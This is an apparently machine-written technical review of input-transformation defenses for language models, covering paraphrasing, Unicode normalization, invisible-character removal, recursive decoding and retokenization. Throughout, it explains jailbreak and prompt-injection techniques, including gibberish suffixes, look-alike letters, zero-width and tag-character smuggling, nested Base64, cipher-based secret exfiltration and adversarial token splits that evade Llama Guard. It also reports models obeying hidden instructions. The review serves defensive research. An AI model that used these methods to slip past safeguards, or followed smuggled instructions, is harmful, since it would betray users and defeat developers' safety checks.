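# Reducing unknown threats to known ones: defenses that map every input into a form the system was hardened against

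## How the design works and what it needs in order to succeed

An input-transformation defense rewrites every input to a computer system before the system reads it. It is meant to protect the system against attacks its builders have never seen, by turning each input into a kind they have prepared the system to handle. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) give a simple case in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They asked a language model for a plan to break into a secure network and added a string of gibberish that an optimization program had found. The model began to write the plan. They then had another language model, ChatGPT, paraphrase the prompt, which kept the request and removed the gibberish without anyone having to recognize it as an attack. Given the paraphrase, the protected model refused, because its developers had trained it to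 refuse plain requests of that sort.

The design has two parts, a map T and a hardened system F. T transforms every input x, whoever sent it. F is a model or program that its builders have trained or tested to behave well on a particular kind of input. F processes the transformed input, and the user receives F(T(x)). In the case above, T is the paraphraser and F is the chatbot with its refusal training. T can be as simple as a rule that changes capitals to lowercase or as complex as a generative model that redraws a photograph. The hardened distribution is the kind of input for which the builders prepared F, together with the relative frequency of each input within it.

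### Attacks and attackers

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that has been deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. In images, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. The best-known attack on language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to withhold. A jailbreak may work for only one question, or it may be universal in the sense used in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), meaning that an attacker can append the same suffix to any harmful question and get an answer.

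Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that a third party, not the user, writes the harmful text. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) describes how AI agents that read documents, browse web pages and call tools can encounter instructions that a third party has placed there, which then redirect the agent from the user's task. The user is a victim of the attack and may never see the injected text.

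How much the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker sends. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a black-box attacker as one who can query a system but knows little or nothing about its insides, and a white-box attacker as one who has full knowledge of it. Against a map and a hardened system, a white-box attacker can read the weights of both (the numbers a model learns in training) and compute gradients through them, i.e., calculate how each small change to the input would change the final output. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against the map and system together. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attacker can adapt without full knowledge. For example, someone who knows only that a paraphraser sits in front of a chatbot can search for wordings that still work after being paraphrased. Jain and colleagues argue that defenses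 for commercial language models should aim mainly at these "gray-box" attackers, who have partial knowledge, because companies keep their weights secret.

The experiments commonly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make the system do what the attacker wants. For classifiers, researchers more often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs the system still classifies correctly after an attacker alters each one within a stated limit.

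### Why training on known attacks leaves others open

The standard way to harden a model is adversarial training. Developers generate attacks while the model is learning and add them to the training examples, each paired with the answer the model should give. Jain and colleagues report that many regard this as the strongest defense in several domains, but that it confers resistance to only a narrow class of attacks. This is because training shapes behavior on the training examples and on inputs the model comes to treat like them, and an attacker can search for inputs outside that set.

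In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built four new attacks on image classifiers and found that existing defenses gave little robustness to attacks absent from their training. In some cases the training did harm. Experiments in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) showed that robustness to elastic deformation, which warps the picture, carried over poorly to other alterations and sometimes made the model weaker against them. A theoretical result in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) ties how well robustness carries over to how much the model's internal features vary across the attacks used in training. This helps a developer only to the extent that the model represents the unforeseen attack similarly to those it was trained on.

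Training a defense on a longer list of attacks does help. In *DARWIN* (2026), Qi, Wu and colleagues trained a guardrail, a separate model that screens prompts, on attacks generated against it by an automated attacker that kept adding new strategies. The guardrail caught on average 95% of the harmful prompts in nine safety benchmarks, more than any other guardrail in their comparison. Leading chatbots have also become harder to jailbreak. The research organization FAR.AI tested four of them for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test, with no universal jailbreak at an estimated cost below $14,000, whereas Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. But a system that resists every attack in a test may still fail against attacks that were not included. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI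 Security Institute (AISI) says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although for certain models its experts needed more and more time to find them. NIST similarly observes that developers mostly adopt defenses because they appear to work, without proof that they will keep working.

### Mapping an input and detecting an attack

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) divides defenses that leave the model itself unchanged into two families, those that detect and reject attacks and those that transform all inputs. A defender who relies on detection still has to anticipate the kinds of attack that will arrive. According to the survey, a detector's performance depends strongly on the type of attack, so a universal detector is hard to build. Detectors also reject some harmless inputs. Jain and colleagues tried a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity, a measure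 of how improbable a text is to a language model. It caught practically every gibberish suffix, but two versions of it also rejected, on average, 6% and 9% of ordinary prompts.

A map does not decide whether an input is hostile. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare the idea to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They were writing about backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model, but the comparison applies equally well to hostile inputs. It slightly understates the side effects of a map, because soap does not alter the hand, whereas a paraphraser alters every innocent prompt that passes through it. The typical error with a map is therefore that the model answers a slightly different question, while a detector typically errs by rejecting a good one.

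In the formal framework of Gluch and colleagues, a defense succeeds against an attacker if it answers the attacker's inputs mostly correctly or flags them at a rate noticeably different from its rate for natural inputs. A map on its own never flags anything, so it can succeed only by answering correctly. Jain and colleagues suggest combining a map with a detector by paraphrasing only the prompts the detector flags, so that a false alarm leads to a reworded prompt instead of a refusal. However, any attack the detector misses then reaches the model unchanged, so protection again depends on recognizing attacks.

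There are also proven limits on detection. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed, under a cryptographic assumption, that language models exist for which no filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that decrypting it takes a long computation, then uses the encrypted bits, which look random, to choose among many innocent-looking wordings of the same request. The model has time to recover the bits and decrypt the instruction, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is an artificial one, designed to do this decoding. But choices of wording can still hide information, and a map, unlike a detector, can change the wording without knowing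 whether it hides anything.

### Conditions on the map and on the system

The composite F(T(x)) is safe only if the map T takes every input an attacker can send into the hardened distribution. This condition is called coverage. The map must also keep the input's meaning, m, which is the part that determines the right answer, such as the sense of a sentence or the object in a photograph. This second condition is called preservation.

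Either condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is difficult. A map that replaced every prompt with the same harmless question would have perfect coverage but be useless, while one that changed nothing would preserve everything, including attacks. Practical designs often have a setting that improves one at the expense of the other. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add random noise to an image and then use a generative model to remove it. Their analysis shows that the noise must be strong enough to wash out the attacker's alterations but weak enough to leave the image recognizable.

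The task determines which parts of an input carry meaning. A map that strips out strings of odd characters preserves the meaning of a recipe request that ends with one, but it loses the meaning of a request to find the bug in a line of code if it strips out the code.

Coverage is harder to achieve for text than for images. Image researchers usually limit how much an attacker can alter a picture, assuming it should still look normal to a person. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody inspects the prompts that go to a chatbot, so the attacker is limited only by the length of text the model can take in. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, and used 513,000 model evaluations in their own tests. Under that proposal, a map could be worth having even if it only made attacks require much more computation.

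The map T must itself withstand attack, and it is often a neural network with weaknesses of its own. This requirement is part of coverage, which has to hold for every input, not just the attacks in circulation when the designers ran their tests. Jain and colleagues, with white-box access to a paraphraser, found a prompt that made it reproduce exactly ten tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of attack text. Image defenses have a poor record here. *DRIFT* (2025), which itself proposes such a defense, reports that many earlier input transformations collapse once the attacker adapts to them.

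Finally, F has to be reliable on what the map produces. Jain and colleagues sent harmful requests, with no suffix attached, to several small open models. Vicuna complied with 5% of them, Guanaco with 31% and Alpaca with 95%. A perfect map would be a strong defense for Vicuna, since removing the suffix would bring the attacker's success rate back to 5%. It would do almost nothing for Alpaca, which has hardly any trained refusal to restore.

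### A bound on the error

A short calculation makes these conditions precise. Fix an input x with meaning m, and suppose T makes some random choices, as a paraphraser does when it samples its words. Let P be the distribution of T(x), and let H be the hardened distribution restricted to inputs that mean m. Suppose the total variation distance between P and H is at most η, which means that the probabilities they give to any set of inputs differ by at most η.

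Now let B be the set of inputs on which F gives a wrong answer for m. The average error of F on m is H(B), the chance that F fails on an input drawn at random from H. The chance that the composite fails on x is P(B). By the definition of the distance, these two probabilities differ by at most η, so

P(B) ≤ H(B) + η.

The error on x is at most η plus the average error on m. If η is 0.02 and F errs on 1% of the inputs in H, the composite errs on x with probability at most 3%. The error probability reaches 3% when the 2% by which the distributions differ falls entirely on inputs where F fails. If F is random, the same bound holds when we replace membership in B with the probability that F errs on each input.

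The right-hand side depends on x only through its meaning. The bound therefore does not change even if an attacker knows T and F completely and searches indefinitely for the most damaging way to phrase m, provided that η holds for every phrasing and that the map makes its random choices after the input arrives, in a way the attacker cannot predict. The bound also combines coverage with preservation, because H contains only inputs that mean m. A map whose output was in the hardened distribution but had a different meaning would have a large η.

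The calculation replaces worst-case behavior, on an input that an attacker picks, with average-case behavior, on an input drawn at random from a distribution. The two can differ enormously. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax office that buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The model correctly classifies 90% of filings drawn at random from the population, but its vendor has built it so that any fraudulent filing can be made to pass with some tiny change, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". The model's average accuracy is real, but it doesn't protect the office against a tax evader who has paid the vendor for the right change.

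Random tests can measure average error. If 300 inputs drawn at random from H produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the average error is below about 1%. A similar number of random tests can't bound the error on the worst input, which may be one in a trillion. Most of the design's appeal is that the builders can test F on random inputs from H and rely on the map to convert an attacker's input into one of that kind.

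The guarantee requires the average error to be small for each meaning m, because the attacker chooses m as well as x. A chatbot that fails on 1% of harmful requests overall may fail every time on one request in a hundred, and the defense would not stop an attacker who wants the answer to that request. The 3% also applies only to a single attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with that probability, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success may be enough for a jailbreak.

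A deterministic map, which always gives the same output for the same input, does much worse. T(x) is then a single point, so if H spreads its probability over many phrasings, the distance between the two is close to 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Suppose that F fails on 1% of the map's possible outputs, and that each phrasing an attacker tries has about a 1% chance of landing on one of them. The attacker then needs about a hundred tries on average to find a prompt that gets through, and that prompt will work every time for anyone who has it. With a random map that satisfies the bound, a prompt that got through once still has at most a 3% chance of getting through again.

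The exception is when a deterministic map sends every phrasing of m to the same form. The builders can then take that form as the whole of H, which makes η zero, and check F on it directly. This no longer holds if any phrasing maps to a different form.

Outside such special cases, researchers cannot practically compute η for prose or photographs because there are far too many relevant inputs to check. They can still use the inequality to get a lower bound on η from an attack's success rate. If an attack on x succeeds 40% of the time, and F errs on only 1% of the inputs in H, then η for that x is at least 0.39. Testing with a strong attack in effect measures how badly coverage fails, but a weak attack yields a low figure whether or not the map is any good.

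### What the map should discard, and what it lets through

The bound is best when η is zero, because the distribution of T(x) then depends only on m. An ideal map keeps only the input's meaning. Two spellings of one address come out alike, and so do a polite request and the same request with gibberish at the end. An attack could exploit any other detail that the map preserves.

Ball and colleagues make this precise. Besides filters that reject prompts, they study "mitigation filters", which may rewrite a prompt while keeping its meaning. A watermark is a hidden statistical mark in generated text, and some watermarks are designed to survive a given class of edits. Ball and colleagues proved that if such a watermark exists, then for some language model there is a way of writing prompts that lets the harmful instruction survive every efficient filter confined to those edits. The model is again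 built to read the hidden message. The theorem does not apply to a map that generates entirely new wording from the meaning alone, because none of the sender's word choices would remain. A paraphraser that swaps synonyms and keeps the order of the sentences falls far short of such a map.

Some attacks are carried by the meaning of the input, so a map that preserves meaning also preserves the attack. Suppose an AI agent has to summarize an email that contains, in plain English, an instruction to forward the user's other messages to a stranger. A faithful paraphrase must keep that instruction, since a map that dropped seemingly hostile sentences would be a detector. A jailbreak that relies on a plausible story about why the person needs the information also survives paraphrase. In terms of the bound, the attacker has picked an m on which the average error of F is high, and reducing η does not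 lower that term. Only changing F, or restricting what F may do, can help against such attacks.

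## Canonical forms for characters and encodings

Some attacks depend only on how a text is written, not on its meaning. Programmers dealt with such attacks long before language models existed, because the same file path, web address or word can usually be written in several ways. They used canonicalization, which selects one of the equivalent representations as the canonical form and converts every input to it. (The term also names a separate formal security notion for backdoored models.) Of all the maps, canonicalization comes nearest to an exact reduction, because it follows a finite list of rules that anyone can test.

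### Decode first, then check

MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, describes a program that accepts a file path only if it starts with "/safe_dir/". In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so "/safe_dir/../" passes the check but leads to "/", the top of the file system, which is outside the permitted folder. The corrected program resolves the dots before checking the path, so it rejects this one.

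The same entry mentions a product that searched web addresses for "<" and other forbidden characters before decoding the addresses. A web address can also represent a character as a percent sign followed by a hexadecimal number, so "<" can be written as "%3C". An attacker who used the coded form got past the search, and the product then decoded it into the forbidden character.

MITRE advises programmers to decode and canonicalize an input before validating it, and never to decode the same input twice. Decoding twice is dangerous because encodings can be nested. For example, "%253C" decodes to "%3C", which decodes to "<". If a program decodes once, checks the text and hands it to a component that decodes it again, the forbidden character appears after the check. A safe program therefore decodes fully, checks the result, and uses exactly the text it checked. MITRE drafted the entry in 2006,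 and current guidance for programmers, such as OpenSSF's *CWE-180*, gives the same advice.

"Fully" here means as far as the final component will decode. A programmer can look up how far a web server decodes its input, but not how far a language model does, because nobody wrote a list of the encodings the model learned to read.

### When two components read the same text differently

The rule also assumes that the component that checks the text interprets it the same way as the component that uses it. If the interpretations differ, an attacker can look for inputs that are harmless under the first but harmful under the second.

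Such disagreements occur in the software that runs language models. According to *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026), the Qwen models come with a configuration file that requests a standard cleanup of the text, NFC normalization, before the text is split into tokens. Three popular programs for running models (vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM) comply, but llama.cpp and ollama ignore the request. The same Korean sentence can therefore reach the same model as many more tokens under one program than under another. Someone who tests the model's refusals on vLLM has not tested what it does with the token sequences that llama.cpp would give it. (A given text can also be split into tokens in more than one way, which is a problem of its own.)

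Cleaning steps can undo one another too. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, inserts invisible characters so that untrusted text can't close the quotation block around it. If a later component deletes invisible characters, as many filters do, it also removes this protection.

### Unicode normalization

The Unicode standard gives each character in the world's writing systems a number, called its code point. Many characters have more than one representation. For example, "Ç" can be a single code point or a plain C followed by a cedilla that attaches to it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls such representations canonically equivalent, meaning that they should always look and behave alike, and specifies how to reduce them to one form. The procedure first splits every composite character into parts that can't be split further. It then sorts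 the accents on each letter into a fixed order, which gives Normalization Form D (NFD). Recombining letters and accents where possible then gives Form C (NFC).

Two stronger forms, NFKD and NFKC, also merge characters that look different but stand for the same abstract character, such as circled digits, the joined letters "ﬁ" and the full-width Latin letters used alongside Chinese and Japanese. This removes more disguises but can also remove meaning. For example, NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25. The Consortium warns that the two stronger forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". These forms suit usernames, which don't need exponents, much better than mathematical questions to a chatbot.

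Joining two normalized strings can produce one that isn't normalized, because an accent at the start of the second string can attach to the letter at the end of the first. An application that assembles a prompt from a user's message and several documents should therefore normalize the finished prompt as well as the pieces.

### Look-alike letters

NFKC turns "cat" written in full-width letters, "ｃａｔ", into the ordinary word. It leaves "cаt" with a Cyrillic а unchanged, correctly, because the Cyrillic а is a different letter from the Latin a, even though the two look the same in most fonts.

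To catch this substitution, a defender needs a separate table of look-alike characters. The Unicode Consortium maintains one as part of its standard on security mechanisms. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo explains that the table covers about 6,565 characters and is meant for detection, such as stopping someone from registering a username that looks like an existing one. A program converts copies of both names with the table and compares the results, leaving the original names unchanged.

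Using the table to replace characters is riskier. The table conflicts with NFKC on 31 characters. One is the old long s (ſ), which NFKC turns into s and the table turns into f, so the result depends on which step runs first. The replacement also damages text in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. The Russian word "сор", which means litter, would become "cop" because all its letters have Latin look-alikes. A designer can limit the replacement to words that mix alphabets, but an attacker can still disguise any word that can be spelled entirely in look-alikes from a single alphabet.

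### Invisible characters

None of the four normalization forms removes invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 were invisible in all three, although the result can vary with the program that displays the text. Unicode also has 256 variation selectors, which normally set the style of the preceding character. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a selector placed after an ordinary letter is invisible but still becomes one or more tokens, and shows that attackers can use this to build jailbreaks.

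*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often language models obey invisible instructions. Each test combined one of 30 trivia questions with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Graves encoded the instruction either in zero-width characters or in tag characters, an invisible copy of the basic Latin alphabet originally added to Unicode for labeling languages. Some prompts also included hints, from a mention of hidden characters to the full rules for decoding them. Graves tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 outputs.

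Without the tool, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the hidden answer most often, in 16.9% of cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 0.1%. With the tool, the rates rose to 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20.6% for GPT-5.2, because the models wrote short programs to decode the characters.

These rates depended heavily on the hints. Without hints or the tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time, and with the tool alone the rate stayed between 0% and 11%. The high figures therefore mainly show what models can decode after being told how. An attacker who controls only a web page or an email would struggle to put that explanation in the system prompt, but one who writes the description of a tool the agent uses might be able to.

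The models also differed in which invisible characters they could read. Given hints and the tool, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters, while Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters. A defender who tested GPT-5.2 only on tag characters would have wrongly concluded that it was safe from invisible text. With a map that deletes both kinds of character, the defender doesn't need to know which ones a model can read.

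Even deletion is easy to get wrong. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* examines a deletion function often recommended for Java programs. Java stores each tag character as two halves. If one pair of halves sits inside another, a single pass deletes the inner pair, and the outer halves then form a new tag character. AWS's corrected function repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, and also removes stray halves. A single pass is enough in Python, which doesn't store characters in halves.

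### The cost to legitimate text

Many invisible characters have a proper use. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control how neighboring letters combine in several Indic scripts, and Graves warns that deleting all zero-width characters can break such text. *enclawed* deletes both, along with a few others. Developers who test such a filter only on English prompts will not notice the damage.

Emoji depend on the same characters. Di Cristofaro (2025) explains in *Data interference* that many emoji that look like one picture are sequences of characters. The face with spiral eyes, for example, consists of a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner and a "dizzy" symbol. Without the joiner, it splits into two emoji. AWS notes that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales are built from tag characters, and that deleting these can leave the model with a plain black flag.

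Graves recommends removing only the specific patterns that hidden messages use. This spares ordinary text, but the filter would miss messages hidden in new ways. A better rule might keep a joiner only between characters where it has a known function and delete it everywhere else. This rule requires knowledge of writing systems, which change slowly, but not of attacks.

### Nested encodings

An attacker can also write a whole message in an encoding such as Base64, which represents any data with letters, digits and a few symbols. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), a study of AI agents, reports that keyword filters tend to miss instructions hidden under several layers of encoding, but the model often recovers their meaning by itself. The study recommends decoding inputs recursively before inspecting them. A program does this by decoding the text repeatedly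 until it reaches a fixed point, where decoding it again changes nothing.

Existing scanners vary in what they decode. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested their scanner for shopping agents against a list of disguises. It caught look-alike letters, zero-width characters, full-width letters and HTML entities (web-page codes for special characters), but missed instructions in Base64 and in the percent-encoding used in web addresses. They did not test combinations of encodings. For these, they recommend decoding until the text stops changing and scanning again at every level. The scanner in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) covers more. It normalizes the text, replaces look-alikes, decodes seven encodings including Base64, then compares four versions of each input with 93 patterns typical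 of attacks.

Both of these are detectors that inspect a canonicalized copy of the input. If the scanner finds nothing, the model receives the original, still disguised, which breaks the old rule that a system should use exactly what it checked. A map would instead pass on the decoded text, so the model's refusal training could act on a plain request.

Converting encodings to a canonical form is harder to do safely than converting characters, because a program can't always determine whether a piece of text is encoded. Any four-letter English word is also valid Base64, although decoding it gives nonsense. Repeatedly applying the cipher ROT13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, never settles on a final form, because applying it twice restores the original. A decoder therefore has to determine which version is the real text, which requires it to recognize disguised input,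 the task that the conversion was supposed to avoid.

*Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that AWS doesn't try to decode every input, because that would take a lot of computation and raise false alarms on product codes, technical documents and programs. AWS's filters check the model's answer instead, and separately try to block requests for an encoded answer.

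### How exact the reduction is

For variations its rules cover, canonicalization meets the coverage condition almost perfectly. If each letter of a ten-letter word has three look-alikes in the table, the word can be spelled more than a million ways, and canonicalization maps them all to one. These spellings add nothing to η in the error bound, so a tester needs to check only one of them. Two paraphrases of the same request still have different canonical forms.

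Builders can also check that the map does what it should. The Unicode Consortium's first design goal for normalization is that equivalent strings have exactly the same normalized form. It follows that normalization is idempotent, i.e., normalizing a second time changes nothing:

T(T(x)) = T(x).

A tester can check idempotence on any number of strings. A failure shows that something is wrong, but passing is not sufficient, since a map that did nothing would also pass. The Unicode Consortium also supplies a file of test cases that every implementation must pass. *Corrigenda to the Unicode Standard* records that the Consortium had to repair its rules on idempotence in 2005.

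A series of idempotent steps need not be idempotent as a whole. For example, NFC does not change an e followed by an invisible character and an acute accent, because the invisible character keeps the accent from combining with the letter. If the next step deletes the invisible character, the e is followed directly by a separate accent, and the text is no longer in NFC. The builders therefore have to repeat the entire series until the text stops changing, and should check that it always stops.

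### What no list of rules covers

A capable language model can read many forms of text that no lookup table covers. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt-injection attacks, describes a gap between what defenses inspect and what the model can read. Its examples include misspellings, anagrams and words written backwards, which a program can't restore to the original by looking up characters one at a time.

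Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, measured this limit on the output side. They gave an AI agent a fake secret and had it read web pages containing instructions to send the secret out in disguise. With no defense, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 56.7% of trials. A guard that searched outgoing messages for the exact secret lowered this only to 50.0%. Rahman and Kim then added rules to the guard for undoing the disguises they had used, and leaks fell to zero. But when they tried three encodings for which the guard had no rule, a simple letter-substitution cipher got through every time. The other two produced no leaks, but only because GPT-4o couldn't produce one encoding correctly and didn't follow the instruction in the other case.

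More rules would have stopped that cipher, but an attacker can invent a new one and explain it in the prompt. The map would have to be about as capable as the model to undo every encoding the model can read. Ball and colleagues' proof about filters much faster than the model relies on the same difference in ability.

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) tested commercial models in August and September 2025 and found that those better at working out a disguised request also tended to go further in carrying it out, with some exceptions. It advises developers to treat decoded text as untrusted until it passes a new check. A map that runs before the model cannot make that check if the model does the decoding itself.

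## Retokenization: restoring or randomizing how text is split

After a program has put every character of a prompt into canonical form, a tokenizer still has to split the text into tokens. The language model receives only the tokens' ID numbers, so splitting the same sentence in two ways gives the model two different inputs, and safety training on one doesn't automatically extend to the other.

Researchers use the word "retokenization" for two defenses with opposite effects. Re-encoding joins the tokens back into text and splits it again in the standard way. This undoes any unusual split an attacker has chosen and brings the input into the distribution the system was hardened on. BPE-dropout splits the text at random to break attacks that depend on an exact sequence of tokens, but this tends to take inputs out of that distribution.

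### How a tokenizer splits text

Most language models today split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, or BPE (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). Developers build the vocabulary of tokens before they train the model. They start with single characters or bytes, find the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and add the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, repeating this until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Each new token comes with a merge rule, and the tokenizer splits new text by applying these rules in the order it learned them.

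Suppose the rules are a+t → at, then c+at → cat, then _+cat → _cat, where the underscore stands for the space before a word. The tokenizer starts with the four tokens _, c, a and t, applies all three rules and ends with the single token _cat. This standard result is the canonical tokenization. The smaller pieces remain in the vocabulary, however, so there are four valid ways to write the word:

- _cat
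- _ + cat
- _ + c + at
- _ + c + a + t

The number of ways to split a text multiplies with each word, so ten words that can each be split four ways give 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million. In general, a text of n characters has n−1 gaps where a token might end, so it can have up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, too many to test a model on all of them.

### Understanding carries over to other splits better than refusal does

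A model trained only on canonical splits can still read most others. Zheng and colleagues gave three models questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text split at random into smaller pieces than usual. Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%. With one token per character, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes this ability to the models reassembling whole words internally.

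The models seem to mistake unusual splits for misspellings. Llama-3.1 could repeat an oddly split word correctly 92% of the time. But when Zheng and colleagues showed it such a word beside a misspelled one, it identified the misspelling only 55.8% of the time, little better than guessing.

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found that refusals carry over less well to non-canonical splits. They took a request for malware to attack a financial institution and sampled splits of it at increasing distances from the canonical one. Three open models tended to comply least with the canonical split. Llama 3 complied more as the distance grew, up to a point, and then less, probably because the splits began to obscure the request's meaning.

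Geh and colleagues then wrote a program to search for the most harmful split of a request without changing its text. It tries every split that differs from the current one by a small edit, keeps the one that makes a cooperative opening to the reply most probable, and repeats. They graded the replies with StrongREJECT, which scores a refusal or a useless answer near 0 and a full answer near 1. On AdvBench, a common collection of harmful requests, the search raised Llama 3's average score from 0.023 to 0.275, while optimized gibberish suffixes raised it only to 0.073. The search also worked on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, with scores of 0.150 and 0.214, but some other attacks did better on those models.

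The same splits helped requests get past Llama Guard, a guardrail. It let through 3% of the AdvBench requests with their canonical split and 16% with the splits the search had found. A filter that is a language model can have the same gap in its training as the model it protects.

Geh and colleagues attribute the gap to the different amounts of data used in pre-training and safety training. In pre-training, a model reads so much text that it learns to understand a word under many different splits. Jain and colleagues suggest that typos help, since they force the tokenizer to break familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. Safety training comes later and uses far less data, nearly all of it canonically split. The model is therefore hardened almost only on canonical splits, although it understands many others.

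### Restoring the canonical split

Re-encoding closes this gap from the input side. If v is the sequence of tokens that arrives, the map is

T(v) = encode(decode(v)).

Every split of a text decodes to the same text, and the encoder always splits that text the same way. Decoding and re-encoding therefore turns all million splits of the ten words above into a single split before they reach the model. As with canonical forms for characters, the choice of split then adds nothing to η.

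According to Geh and colleagues, re-encoding solves the problem completely if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that decoding loses no information. They point out that most real tokenizers are not bijective because different tokens can decode to the same string. In Gemma 2, for example, tokens 330 and 235317 both decode to the letter q. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

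These counts measure how much information decoding can lose, not how many attacks get past the defense. If an attacker sends the unusual token for q, the decoder turns it into the letter q and the encoder then produces the usual token, so the model still receives the canonical split. A conflict matters only when the choice between two tokens with the same text carries meaning.

Control tokens are the main risk in retokenization. A chat program marks the start of a user's turn with a special token, which decodes to a short string that anyone can type. If the program decoded and re-encoded a whole conversation, markers typed by a user would be indistinguishable from its own. It should therefore re-encode only text from users and documents, treat any typed markers as ordinary characters, and insert the real markers afterwards.

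The simplest way to enforce re-encoding is to accept only text. Users of a commercial chatbot normally send a string, which the company's server tokenizes, so they cannot choose the split. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that such an interface blocks their attack. Their search also needs the probabilities the model gives to its possible replies, which many companies keep private. A company that wants this protection must enforce re-encoding on every route into the model, including any that accept token IDs for fine-tuning or other technical work.

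A text-only interface can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone running the model can skip the tokenizer. They could also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, as Jain and colleagues note.

Retokenization can also hurt honest users, because an unusual split sometimes works better. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as commas do, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. A company could adopt that grouping for everyone, but it would then have to test its model's refusals on the new splits.

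Re-encoding has no effect on attacks that are in the text itself. Gibberish suffixes, real misspellings and stray spaces have canonical splits like any other text, so they pass through unchanged. Since Llama-3.1 could hardly distinguish an odd split from a misspelling, an attacker limited to text might get some of the same effect by misspelling the request. A spelling corrector could undo that but, unlike re-encoding, it would not be an exact map.

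### Splitting at random

BPE-dropout began as a training technique, and Jain and colleagues tried it as a defense in 2023. As the tokenizer splits the text, it skips each available merge with a probability called the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.4, the word _cat stays whole only if all three merges go ahead, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. It becomes _ + cat with probability 0.144, _ + c + at with probability 0.24, and four single characters with probability 0.4.

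Jain and colleagues reasoned that an optimized suffix probably works only as a particular combination of tokens, whereas a model can still read an ordinary sentence that has been broken into pieces. They tried dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.8 against suffixes they had optimized on two models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and averaged the results over four runs. They also tested Falcon, which has a different vocabulary. A rate of 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. In one example, Vicuna explained how to make counterfeit money when the prompt was split normally. It refused at a rate of 0.4, and at 0.8 it replied that it didn't understand the question.

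The table gives the share of harmful requests with which each model complied.

| Model | Dropout rate | Request with suffix | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Vicuna | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Guanaco | 0 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Guanaco | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Falcon | 0 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Falcon | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The defense weakened the attack on Vicuna, but the attack still succeeded about half the time. By the error bound, η must average at least 0.52 − 0.06 = 0.46 over these prompts, so the map is far from achieving coverage. The defense did not help Falcon, but there was little room for improvement because Falcon already complied with most harmful requests that had no suffix.

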